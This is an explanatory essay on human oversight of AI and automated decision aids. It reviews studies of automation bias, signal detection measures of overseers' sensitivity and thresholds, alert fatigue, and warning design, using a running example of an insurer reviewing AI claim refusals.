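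Whether this protection carries over to other work depends on feedback. In the simulator, a wrong repair order left the alarm on, so participants soon learned that the aid had failed. An overseer who wrongly pays a water damage claim may never find out, because the homeowner has no reason to complain. The error rates probably won't carry over, since even in earlier experiments with much the same task, the share of participants who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from 21% to 75%.

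People have little reason to keep checking an aid that performs at a steady level. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, using a flight simulation with 40 participants. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

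After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. Some of the constant automation was consistently poor, so consistency seems to have mattered as well as quality. However, the result concerns omission errors, or missed failures, which are only indirect evidence of how often participants checked the automation.

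When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently and the pattern of reliability made no difference. That suggests a simple remedy, which is to give overseers nothing else to do. But Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in single tasks too, including the reading of heart traces and cancer scans. One possible explanation is that a person with free attention can easily check a gauge, whereas a heart trace takes effort to interpret even when there is no other work. A light workload would then help most where the evidence is easy to read. (Attention can also fade over a long series of approvals, even when each one is easy.)

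### Telling people to verify, and adding a second person

Much of the early evidence on automation bias comes from Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA on cockpit automation. In a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who used this checklist, 75% shut down that engine, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist.

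In *Automation*, Skitka reports a later experiment with 80 students on a simpler flight task. Participants used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and told them which action to take. The experimenters explained that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always correct.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Participants without an aid responded correctly to 97% of these six events, compared with 65% for participants with one. (The report also gives an average of 2.44 missed events per aided participant, which would put their rate at about 59%.) On six other occasions, the aid recommended an action that the gauges or the map contradicted. Participants followed these recommendations 3.92 times on average, and almost a quarter followed all six.

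The aid's instructions were correct 94% of the time, but participants estimated about 82%, so excessive faith in its accuracy doesn't explain their commission errors well. Participants who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more of these errors, with a correlation of 0.66. People can apparently hand responsibility to an aid even when they underestimate its accuracy. Doing so was not clearly a mistake here, because the aided group still responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 out of 100 compared with 84 for the unaided group.

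In a follow-up, Skitka compared 48 people working alone with 48 two-person crews. Some participants were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others that they had to. A third group was told to verify the instructions and was also taught about automation bias and how to avoid it. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

Neither the second person nor the word "Verify" had a detectable effect on either kind of error. Training about the bias reduced commission errors to an average of 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.31 for people who had only been told that they must verify and 3.84 under the ordinary instructions. It did not reduce omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in the published version of the study. A plausible reason is that seeing an instruction on the screen can remind people of a warning about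 following instructions, whereas an unannounced event gives them no such reminder.

The crew result is weaker evidence against a second reviewer than it may seem. The co-pilots had 75 multiplication problems to solve, only the pilots could respond to events, and both crew members saw the aid's instructions. An insurer would probably gain little from adding a second busy overseer who sees the same recommendation as the first. But the experiment did not test a second reviewer who judges a case before seeing the recommendation.

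### The cost of checking

People check less when checking takes more work. In the first space-capsule experiment, participants completed 97.6% of the necessary checks when a fault required two readings, and 93.1% when it required three or four. They completed 91.1% for the hardest faults, which required them to open two readings and adjust the system to see how it responded.

The most automated aid made a difference only for those hardest faults. Participants who used it opened the readings but tended to skip the adjustments. They were the only group that never had to carry out repairs while using their aid, and Manzey and colleagues suggest that the habit of not acting carried over to their checking. If they are right, an approve button could discourage an overseer from checks that require action, such as telephoning the plumber, even when the overseer can still do them.

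Skipping a check can also be reasonable. Suppose that a recommendation is wrong with probability *w*, that a check would reveal the error with probability *d*, that following wrong advice costs *L*, and that the check costs *C*. On average, the check is worth making when

*w* × *d* × *L* > *C*.

If the insurer buys a better detector, whose recommendations to pay $4,200 are wrong one time in 20, a check that reveals 80% of errors would save an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $4,200, or $168 per claim. That justifies opening a photograph, which costs a few seconds of wages, but not a $300 visit from an assessor. With the original detector, which is wrong in 11 of 13 flagged claims, the same visit would save about $2,800 on average.

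The calculation is different for an overseer, who spends the time on the check while the insurer bears most of the loss. The worst case is looking without taking anything in, because the overseer still spends all of *C* while *d* falls towards zero.

*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that people using decision-support systems often have no practical way to verify the advice independently before they must decide, whereas chatbot users can quickly look up a fact elsewhere. A high rate of checking among chatbot users is therefore a poor guide to how often a claims overseer will check.

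The effort that checking takes also affects whether accepting advice unchecked counts as bias. For Jovchevski and colleagues, contrary evidence is accessible if a person with the expertise their role requires could, with their best effort, recognise it as contrary. Evidence that is in the system but would take an unreasonable amount of work to reach is not accessible. By this standard, an overseer who ignores a photograph one click away may be biased, but one who misses evidence in a 200-page file is not if they have only ten seconds per claim, which is too little time to find it.

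### Giving up a correct judgement

In the space-capsule experiments, few people knew about the contrary evidence and followed the aid anyway. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) examined this behaviour differently, by recording experts' own judgements before showing them any advice. Twenty-eight people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the estimates on the same images with an AI system's prediction on the screen.

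The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, the expert moved to the AI's side of the threshold. The AI was right in 29 of those cases and wrong in 38, and the researchers report those 38 as an automation bias rate of about 7%. The advice still brought estimates closer to the truth on average, which is possible because many estimates can improve without crossing the threshold while a few cross it in the wrong direction.

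An expert can also cross the threshold without accepting the AI's figure. The weight that someone gives to advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

The weight a person gives to advice is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt it completely. Suppose an expert correctly estimates a figure at 30%, and the AI then suggests 10%. If the expert splits the difference and answers 20%, the weight is 0.5 and a correct judgement has become an error. Rosbach and colleagues found an average of 0.51 on a closely related measure, so such compromise was typical.

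The 7% rate is hard to interpret. It counts all aided estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert was initially wrong, so the rate among cases where such a reversal was possible must be higher. But people who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, sometimes change their answers without any advice. Some of the 38 reversals may therefore have happened anyway, and the experiment had no group that repeated the estimates without advice to show how many.

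Half of the estimates in each round had a ten-second countdown. The number of reversals was the same with and without it, 19 out of 280 each. The average error in those cases was larger with the countdown, 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4, but the difference could be chance because there were so few cases and the errors varied so widely. The evidence that people relied on the AI more under time pressure is somewhat better. The measure of reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant but modest increase.

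Jovchevski and colleagues use an earlier report of this experiment to illustrate what they call strong automation bias, in which a person follows an automated cue even after attending to evidence against it. In weak automation bias, the person never consults readily accessible evidence. They associate the weak form with negligence and the strong form with undue deference, which means treating the machine's judgement as more authoritative than one's own.

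They consider the objection that such deference may be rational. A pathologist who is unsure of an estimate and has found the AI reliable has good reason to move towards the AI's estimate. They reply that overtrust depends on how well the system performs, however confident its user is. In their example, a loan officer knows that a scoring system was trained on data with too few gig workers, yet lets its score override a favourable judgement of an applicant with irregular income.

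The example is convincing because the officer knew of a weakness that applied to this applicant. A wrong outcome alone would not have shown bias. Suppose an expert is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases and an AI in 90%, with independent errors. Only the expert will be right in 8% of cases, and only the AI in 18%. An expert who always defers to the AI gives up a correct judgement in 8% of cases, a higher rate than the pathologists', but is still right more often than without the AI. To show strong bias, a researcher has to compare the corrections with the reversals, or show that the person had a specific reason to doubt the advice. In the pathology study, reversals outnumbered corrections by 38 to 29, which is some evidence of too much deference, although the margin is small.

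The four space-capsule participants who opened every reading but could not report what they had seen don't fit either category well. They consulted the evidence, so their error was not the weak form, but they gave no sign of knowing that the evidence contradicted the aid. Calling them negligent seems harsh when they carried out every check their training required. The distinction is more useful for assigning blame than for designing a dashboard, where the designer also has to consider whether people who open the right evidence will notice what is in it.

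## How a recommendation changes the evidence an overseer requires

Two overseers can notice the same stains in a photograph of a floor and still decide differently, because one wants more proof before reversing a refusal. A recommendation might change how much proof a person wants without changing what they notice. A simple count of mistakes doesn't distinguish a change in the proof someone wants from a change in what they notice, but signal detection theory has a separate measure for each.

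### Hits, false alarms and two measures

Suppose an overseer reviews the insurer's 585 flagged decisions, 90 of which are wrong, taking the detector's choice of flags as given. The overseer judges from each file how likely the decision is to be wrong. Wrong decisions usually look more suspicious, but some correct refusals look suspicious too, like the one where the plumber wrote "joint failed suddenly", and some wrong ones look fine. The overseer therefore needs a threshold, a strength of evidence above which they overturn the decision.

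Overturning a wrong decision is a hit, and leaving it in place is a miss. Overturning a correct decision is a false alarm. The hit rate *H* is the share of wrong decisions that the overseer overturns, and the false alarm rate *F* is the share of correct decisions that they overturn. An overseer who overturns 72 of the 90 wrong decisions and 99 of the 495 correct ones has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20%. The two measures are

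*d'* = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

*c* = −0.5 × [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Z(50%) is 0, Z(80%) is about 0.84 and Z(20%) is about −0.84. For this overseer, *d'* is therefore 0.84 + 0.84, or 1.68, and *c* is 0.

Sensitivity, *d'*, is the distance between the overseer's average impression of wrong decisions and their average impression of correct ones. When it is zero, the overseer can't tell wrong decisions from correct ones. The evidence threshold, *c*, is the position of the overseer's cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. The overseer demands more evidence before overturning a decision when *c* is positive, and less when it is negative. Both formulas assume that the two sets of impressions are normally distributed with equal spread, which is only sometimes true. The measures suit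 any choice about whether to act. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies them to language models and counts a false alarm when a model acts but shouldn't.

In these terms, an overseer who opens the photograph but doesn't notice the rot has a sensitivity problem, while one who sees the rot and still clicks "Reverse and pay" has too low a threshold for reversing.

### A test with five interfaces

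In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) measured both quantities in 290 people recruited online. Participants judged whether a particular theme was present in each set of 16 words, some chosen to mislead. They solved ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. One group had no AI assistance. The others used different interfaces with AI output that the researchers had prepared in advance. This output was right 70% of the time.

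| Interface | Threshold compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Tools for exploring evidence, no recommendation | −0.09 (not statistically significant) |

Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw only a recommendation took an average of 28.9 seconds per decision, while those who explored evidence without one took 48.5 seconds. A manager who looked only at accuracy and speed would choose to show the recommendation alone, without learning that it had changed which mistakes people made.

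Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations lower the amount of evidence people require. But the "signal" in their analysis was the presence of a theme, not an error by the AI, so a lower threshold means that people more readily said a theme was present. It doesn't show that they more readily accepted the AI's advice, or that an overseer would be more willing to overturn a decision.

The unaided threshold was also very strict, at 1.16 in the statistical model. Even the largest fall leaves it at about 0.82, so these participants were still reluctant to say that a theme was present. If about half the puzzles contained the theme, a lower threshold would ordinarily be an improvement.

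The measured threshold could fall even if people kept the same standard of evidence. Suppose someone has a sensitivity of 1 and a threshold of 1.16, and copies the AI's answer on one puzzle in five without thinking. If the AI finds 70% of the real themes and wrongly reports a theme in 30% of the puzzles without one, the person's measured threshold drops to about 0.85, although they judge the other four puzzles exactly as before. Their measured sensitivity falls only to about 0.89, a change that a study could easily miss. Occasional copying could therefore produce a shift about as large as the biggest one in the experiment. The errors are the same either way, but telling people to apply a stricter standard won't help in cases where they just copy the AI.

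The threshold for the group that explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from the control group's, but the estimate of −0.09 has a standard error of 0.06, so a true shift of −0.19 would not be very surprising. The gap between this group and the one that saw a plain recommendation could be due to chance. The gap of 0.25 between this group and the one that saw a recommendation with an explanation is much more convincing. These results don't settle whether tools for exploring evidence are a good remedy, since the tools also take time to use.

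Thresholds fell between the training and testing phases for people who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, but did not fall detectably in the control group or among people who only explored evidence. Benk and Miller suggest that people adapt their strategy to save effort when an answer is available. That seems plausible, but ten puzzles per phase is a small sample for measuring a person's habits. If half the puzzles contained a theme, one different answer on those puzzles would change a person's hit rate by 20 percentage points.

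The paper also concludes that experts are just as susceptible to recommendations as novices, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The "experts" were members of the public with more knowledge relevant to the task. They had higher sensitivity, but knowledge did not predict how strict or lenient their threshold was overall. To show that recommendations swayed them just as much, one would have to compare the size of the shift in people with more and less knowledge. Even that comparison would provide little evidence about professionals. Still, the experiment gives no reason to assume that experts are immune.

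### The same shift among 585 flagged claims

Nobody has measured how far a recommendation moves a claims overseer's threshold, so the table below uses an illustrative shift of 0.34 in each direction for the overseer with a sensitivity of 1.68. Advice to reverse the AI system's decisions might lower the threshold, and advice to uphold them might raise it. The last column shows the number of wrong decisions after review, which is the week's original 100 minus those the overseer corrects plus the correct decisions they overturn.

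| Overseer's threshold | Wrong decisions overturned (of 90) | Correct decisions overturned (of 495) | Flagged claims decided correctly | Wrong decisions at the end of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed to overturn, *c* = −0.34 | 79 | 152 | 72% | 173 |
| Neutral, *c* = 0 | 72 | 99 | 80% | 127 |
| Pushed to uphold, *c* = +0.34 | 62 | 59 | 85% | 97 |
| Upholds everything | 0 | 0 | 85% | 100 |

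The recommendation to uphold raises the overseer's accuracy from 80% to 85%, but the overseer also lets ten more wrong decisions stand. Measured by accuracy alone, oversight has improved. Yet someone who upheld every decision without opening a file would be almost as accurate, because most flagged decisions are correct.

The improvement may be real. Compared with the neutral overseer, the overseer pushed to uphold leaves ten more wrong decisions in place but overturns about 40 fewer correct ones. That is better if every mistake is equally bad. The neutral overseer does better only if leaving a wrong decision in place causes more than about four times as much harm as overturning a correct one. That could be true if upholding a wrong decision typically leaves a family without money for repairs, while overturning a correct one typically leads to a payment the insurer can afford.

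### When the threshold ought to move

A neutral threshold, then, isn't necessarily the right one. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe a model in which the person sets a different threshold after each kind of judgement from an aid. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the best setting depends on the probability *p* that the case needs action, given what the aid has reported. With normal curves of equal spread, it is

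*c* = ln[(1 − *p*) / *p*] / *d'*

For the flagged claims, *p* is 90/585, or about 15%, which gives a threshold of about 1.01. An overseer with that threshold would overturn about 39 wrong decisions and 16 correct ones, leaving 77 wrong decisions at the end of the week. The best threshold falls as misses become more harmful. It would be far higher for unflagged claims, since only about one in a thousand of those decisions is wrong. A flag therefore justifies requiring less evidence than usual, but this detector's flags are false too often to justify a neutral threshold when all mistakes count equally.

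*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) analyses a judge who learns only whether an algorithm recommends jail. The judge's best decision rule uses a different threshold of evidence for each recommendation, because the recommendation gives the judge new information. A shift in the threshold therefore does not by itself prove automation bias. The shift would have to be larger than the reliability of the advice justifies.

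Leaning towards a better adviser can improve accuracy. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models the person's task as telling correct advice from incorrect advice, so a low threshold means accepting advice readily. In the earlier example, an expert is right in 80% of cases and an AI in 90%, with independent errors. If the expert accepts 90% of the advice that would correct a mistake and 50% of the advice that would introduce one, the expert ends up right in about 92.2% of cases. An expert who is equally good at judging advice but applies a neutral threshold reaches about 91.2%. The gain is small, and leaning towards the AI becomes a disadvantage if the AI is much less accurate than the person.

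People sometimes rely too little on an aid. Bartlett and McCarley cite earlier experiments in which participants moved their thresholds in the right direction after an aid's judgement, but by less than the ideal amount. In their own experiments, people judged whether images of random dots contained more blue or more orange, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. Their sensitivity with the aid fell well short of the statistical ideal and came closest to the two least efficient of seven models for combining the judgements. This is the opposite of the danger in the icing experiment. Participants in the dot task had nothing further to investigate and the aid was nearly always right, so more deference would have helped.

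Bartlett and McCarley also warn that if people tend to agree with an aid, their threshold will look different depending on the aid's judgement. For an oversight dashboard, it would help to calculate *H* and *F* separately for cases where the screen recommends overturning and those where it recommends upholding, because a single average could hide two large shifts in opposite directions.

### What effective oversight requires

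*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to supervision, treating errors by the AI system as the signal. In their account, effective oversight depends on detecting these errors reliably. An overseer needs enough sensitivity to distinguish errors from sound outputs, and a suitable tendency to report an error once they have some evidence of one. Training or better evidence can't make up for a threshold so high that the overseer almost never acts. Willingness to act also does little good if the overseer can't recognise errors.

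Langer and colleagues also count unfair outputs as errors, which creates a difficulty that the plumbing claim doesn't have. For example, an AI system might refuse leak claims more often in a district of old houses. Each refusal may be correct if fairness means treating identical pipes identically, but some of the same refusals may be part of an unfair pattern if fairness means refusing valid claims equally often in every district. Hits and false alarms can't be counted until someone chooses a standard. Two overseers with different standards will seem to have poor sensitivity when they are in fact judging by different definitions of fairness.

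Benk and Miller recommend displays that help people keep a stable, independent threshold. A threshold that doesn't depend on the wording on a button is a sensible aim, but it shouldn't be completely stable, because an overseer should become more ready to intervene when the system starts to fail.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), participants adjusted far too little as an AI system became less accurate. Forty-eight doctors and final-year medical students classified heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from the system, which they had learned was 96% accurate in validation. Over four blocks of ten recordings, its actual accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from about 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Since every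 recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, they must have followed 42% of the recommendations.

Half the participants also gave an answer before seeing the advice, and the accuracy of those answers did not fall detectably. Their confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. Schlicker and colleagues found no effect of experience, but with so few participants, 18 of them students, the study could have missed one. It did not calculate participants' sensitivity or threshold for detecting the AI's errors, so either could explain the failure. But people who could still classify the sounds unaided and then gave way to wrong advice seem to have required too much evidence before contradicting the AI.

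Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible tests for oversight. It succeeds if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they do no worse than the person alone. The doctors failed the first test while the AI was reliable and the second once it wasn't. The insurer's neutral overseer also fails the first test, ending the week with 127 wrong decisions instead of 100, unless misses are so harmful that the extra corrections outweigh the false alarms. Gaube and colleagues set a higher standard for the most demanding form of oversight, in which people correct the system's errors, leave its sound outputs alone and eventually do better than either the AI or the people would alone.

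### When the label says "AI"

A display can affect whether people intervene even when its advice stays the same. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to each review one piece of student work with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, randomly attributed to a colleague or to an AI system. The grade was always wrong. Some teachers saw work with four of the five answers correct, for which the fair grade was 8, and others saw work with only one correct, for which it was 2. The page marked each answer as right or wrong, so the fair grade was easy to work out.

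When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades were about 1.38 points from the fair grade if the proposal was labelled as a colleague's and 1.58 points if it was labelled as an AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened this gap by 0.30 points, or 22%, with a plausible range of about 0.1 to 0.5 points. Teachers in both groups corrected only about half of the three-point error, and the label made a modest difference to how much they corrected.

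When the proposed grade was too generous, the gaps were 1.93 points for the colleague and 1.81 for the AI. This difference could easily be chance, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. However, a separate test that combined the two scenarios found that the label's effect differed between them. People who oversee claims decisions might similarly let an AI system's harsh refusals stand more readily than its generous payments, though nobody has tested that.

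It is less clear why the label mattered. In the harsh case, Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as competent, and a smaller part to teachers seeing it as responsible for its decisions. But they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying their choice. The effect was clearest among younger, more educated and more technically confident teachers, although the differences between subgroups were uncertain.

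Because the answers were already marked, the label probably affected teachers' willingness to change the grade more than their ability to see that it was wrong. The experiment can't confirm this because it included no correct grades, and so provides no false alarm rate from which to calculate *d'* or *c*. A teacher who distrusted every grade would have looked like an excellent overseer. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) identifies the same flaw in tests that score only the errors people catch, and recommends placing true but surprising statements among the errors. An insurer that plants wrong decisions in an overseer's queue would also need to include correct decisions that look suspicious, such as the refusal with the rotten floorboards.

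## Warnings, severity colours and ranked queues

In the grading experiment, a label changed how much teachers corrected a plainly wrong grade. Colours, sounds and positions on a screen can also change how people act on the same facts.

A warning normally reports a state, as a status display does, but people often take it as an instruction. A definition of "alarm" quoted in *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* includes the words "requiring a response". US certification rules for airliners require red for conditions that need the crew's immediate response, and amber or yellow for those that need immediate awareness and a later response. Pilots who see a red light therefore know how soon to act before they know what has happened.

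The insurer's detector can only estimate that a refusal may be wrong. A designer could show that estimate in grey type below the documents, or in a red banner at the top of the screen that reads "Wrongful refusal" and comes with a chime. The banner adds no evidence about the pipe, but it leaves out the word "may", its colour suggests that waiting is dangerous, and its chime interrupts whatever the overseer was reading. If the banner sits next to "Reverse and pay", that button looks like the obvious response.

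In 2010 an engine on a Qantas A380 failed soon after take-off from Singapore, and the debris damaged many other systems. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, describe how the crew spent more than 90 minutes dealing with alerts that listed actions to take. The alerts often directed them to repeat the same actions, even as a fuel leak put the aircraft further out of balance. The crew eventually stopped following the listed actions, worked out which systems still functioned, and landed safely. The software could match an action to each fault, but it couldn't determine whether that action still made sense with so many faults at once.

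A warning can also fail when it does not suggest an action. In 2007, a starter valve stuck open on an American Airlines MD-82, which caused a light to come on. The pilots were unsure what it meant and did not open the relevant checklist. Moments later, the engine-fire alert sounded. A clear instruction might have helped, though the pilots had very little time to follow one.

### Acting on warnings and relying on silence

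Joachim Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) and *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) distinguish two ways of depending on a warning system: compliance, which means acting when the system gives a warning, and reliance, which means not acting when it gives none. An overseer who reverses a flagged refusal complies with the detector, and one who leaves the 9,415 unflagged decisions alone relies on it.

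In principle, false alarms should weaken only compliance, and misses only reliance. Someone who learns that most flags are wrong has no new reason to distrust unflagged decisions. *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports a test of this with people who flew a simulated uncrewed aircraft while watching for system faults. Misses affected only reliance, as expected, but false alarms seemed to affect both compliance and reliance. The measures were too insensitive to settle the question.

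*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports a more precise test with 32 students. Participants followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that took mental arithmetic to read. The gauge showed a failure in half of the 80 trials. Some participants had no aid, and others had a voice alert that was either always correct or wrong in 32 of the 80 trials. One faulty alert gave only false alarms, while the other made only misses, staying silent for 32 of the 40 failures. Participants knew which kind of error to expect.

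| Aid | Sensitivity to failures (*d'*) | Average time to report a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 seconds |
| False alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 seconds |
| Misses | 2.61 | 0.88 seconds |

The aid with false alarms was worse than no aid on both measures. When an alert was genuine, participants with this aid took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.37 seconds for those whose aid only missed failures. Those given false alarms presumably stopped to check the gauge, but they still went along with 35% of the false alarms. Participants whose aid missed failures overlooked only 5% of those failures.

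False alarms also reduced reliance. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so participants could safely have ignored the gauge when the aid was silent. Yet at those times they followed the target less accurately than people with the perfect aid, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. An earlier eye-tracking experiment by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, had suggested the same effect.

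One explanation is that people notice false alarms at once but may never discover a miss. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task*, made both errors equally visible by giving feedback after every answer. Sixty students looked for a digit in blurred images after seeing a red cue (digit present) or a green one (digit absent). The researchers measured the two kinds of dependence as shifts in the evidence threshold *c*:

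compliance = *c* without a cue − *c* after a red cue

reliance = *c* after a green cue − *c* without a cue

Green cues were right 90% of the time in two of the groups. Participants relied on them when red cues were right 95% of the time, but showed no reliance when red cues were right only 75% of the time. Changing the accuracy of the green cues had no detectable effect on compliance with the red ones. The difference in visibility therefore can't fully explain the results. People may fear misses more than false alarms, and stop trusting the absence of a warning as soon as they have any reason to doubt the system.

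Other results don't fit this pattern. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found that participants trusted green lights that were right at least 86% of the time, however often the red ones were wrong. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that people in driving experiments ignored warnings whether their reliability was high or low. The effect of false alarms on reliance probably depends on the task, and less reliance isn't always harmful. In the joystick experiment, the extra watching was wasted because silence always meant that nothing was wrong. The insurer's unflagged claims, however, contain ten errors that only a somewhat distrustful overseer would find.

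### How often a flag is right

The share of flags that are right depends on how common errors are as well as on the detector. If *b* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *H* the detector's hit rate and *F* its false alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = (*b* × *H*) / [*b* × *H* + (1 − *b*) × *F*]

For the insurer this is (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 15%. If the AI system improved and got only 50 claims a week wrong, the same detector would flag 45 wrong decisions and about 498 correct ones, so only about 8% of its flags would be right. Overseers could lose patience with the detector because the AI system had improved, even though the detector itself hadn't changed.

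The insurer could make the detector stricter, so that it catches 70% of wrong decisions and flags 1% of correct ones.

| | Original setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Correct decisions flagged | 495 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 41% |
| Wrong decisions not flagged | 10 | 30 |
| Review time at five minutes per flag | 49 hours | 14 hours |

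The detector's sensitivity is about 2.9 at both settings, so only its evidence threshold has changed. The original setting produces 416 more flags than the stricter one, and 20 of them mark errors, so reviewers need about 104 minutes to reach each of those errors. They need about 12 minutes for each of the 70 errors flagged at the stricter setting.

Overseers also make mistakes on false flags. The neutral overseer from the earlier example, who overturns 80% of wrong decisions and 20% of correct ones, ended the week with 127 wrong decisions. With the stricter detector, the same overseer would end with 64, after correcting 56 errors and introducing about 20. But 44 of the original errors would remain, compared with 28 at the original setting. The original setting is therefore better only if leaving an error in place does more than about five times as much harm as introducing one. This assumes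 that the overseer judges the remaining flags equally well, but they may be harder cases.

Some detectors offer a much better trade-off between missed events and false alarms. *Sensor Modality Versus Pretraining for Recognising Bed-Exit–Relevant Postural Transitions* tested a model that uses wearable-sensor data to recognise when someone is getting out of bed. At a low threshold, the model detected 94.1% of bed exits with 4.0 false alarms an hour; at a high threshold, it detected 87.0% with 0.7. A ward would have to decide whether having fewer false alarms is worth missing more exits.

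### Ignored alerts and correct overrides

Alert fatigue means that people respond to alerts less often or less carefully because they receive too many. Much of the field evidence comes from software that warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and doses as they prescribe. A systematic review by Poly and colleagues (2020), *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found average override rates between 46% and 96%. The share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100% across studies. Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that doctors treating outpatients overrode about 53% of 157,483 alerts. About half of a sample of those overrides were appropriate, ranging from 12% for warnings about kidney function to 92% for allergy warnings.

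A doctor may be right to override an allergy alert if the patient has since taken the drug safely, or an interaction alert if the hospital is already monitoring the patient's blood. Likewise, a perfect overseer of the insurer's flags would dismiss all 495 false ones, which make up 85% of the total. An 85% override rate could therefore reflect perfect oversight or dismissing alerts without reading them, so an auditor has to find out how many of the dismissed alerts were true.

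*From perception to response*, a review of wearable monitors for hospital patients, recommends treating staff responses to alerts as a separate outcome. Researchers would record whether staff acknowledged an alert, whether they assessed the patient at the bedside and what they did next. Some hospitals in the review dropped alarms and had nurses examine trends at scheduled times. This reduced the immediate burden of alerts, but patients then depended on nurses doing the scheduled reviews.

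Four experiments by Manzey and colleagues, with 256 participants in total, help to distinguish sensibly ignoring alarms from carelessly ignoring them. Participants did arithmetic while inspecting containers of a chemical. An alarm flagged 80% of the faulty containers and 40% of the sound ones. The experimenters varied the share of alarms that were correct from 10% to 90% by changing how many containers were faulty.

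In the experiment where participants could not check the alarms, 35 people received alarms that were right half the time or less, and 16 of them ignored more than 90% of these alarms. This was reasonable. Missed faults and needless repairs lost participants the same number of points, so without other evidence, the best strategy was to ignore every alarm from a source that was usually wrong.

In the next experiment, participants could inspect each container's data, which took about eight seconds. Given this option, they checked most alarms, even when only 10% were right. They made the correct decision on 98% of alarms in that condition, but on only 82% when 70% of the alarms were right. This seems to be mainly because people acted on the more reliable alarms without checking them. Overseers can therefore make worse decisions on alarms when more of the alarms are right, although the time saved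 may be worth the extra errors.

Nearly doubling the time needed for a check reduced checking only slightly. Adding a third task had a larger effect. With the extra task, three of the 12 participants whose alarms were right 10% of the time ignored over 90% of them, and people more often acted without checking when 70% of alarms were right. For the insurer, this suggests that overseers will open flagged files if the evidence is easy to reach and they have few other duties. But the measured part of each session lasted less than half an hour, so the experiments can't show whether people keep checking for months.

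### Warnings that show likelihood

Designers can also grade warnings by how likely they are to be right. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* describes hospital software that can label a notification with the probability that its alarm is false. A severity colour instead shows how bad a problem would be if it were real. If a dashboard uses red for both, an overseer can't tell a probable small underpayment from a remote chance that a family will lose its home.

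In Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk's *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014), 44 students did the container task with one of three warning systems and no way of checking. Each system gave 68 alerts per 100 containers.

| System | Alert | Number of alerts | Share that were right | Alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alert level | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
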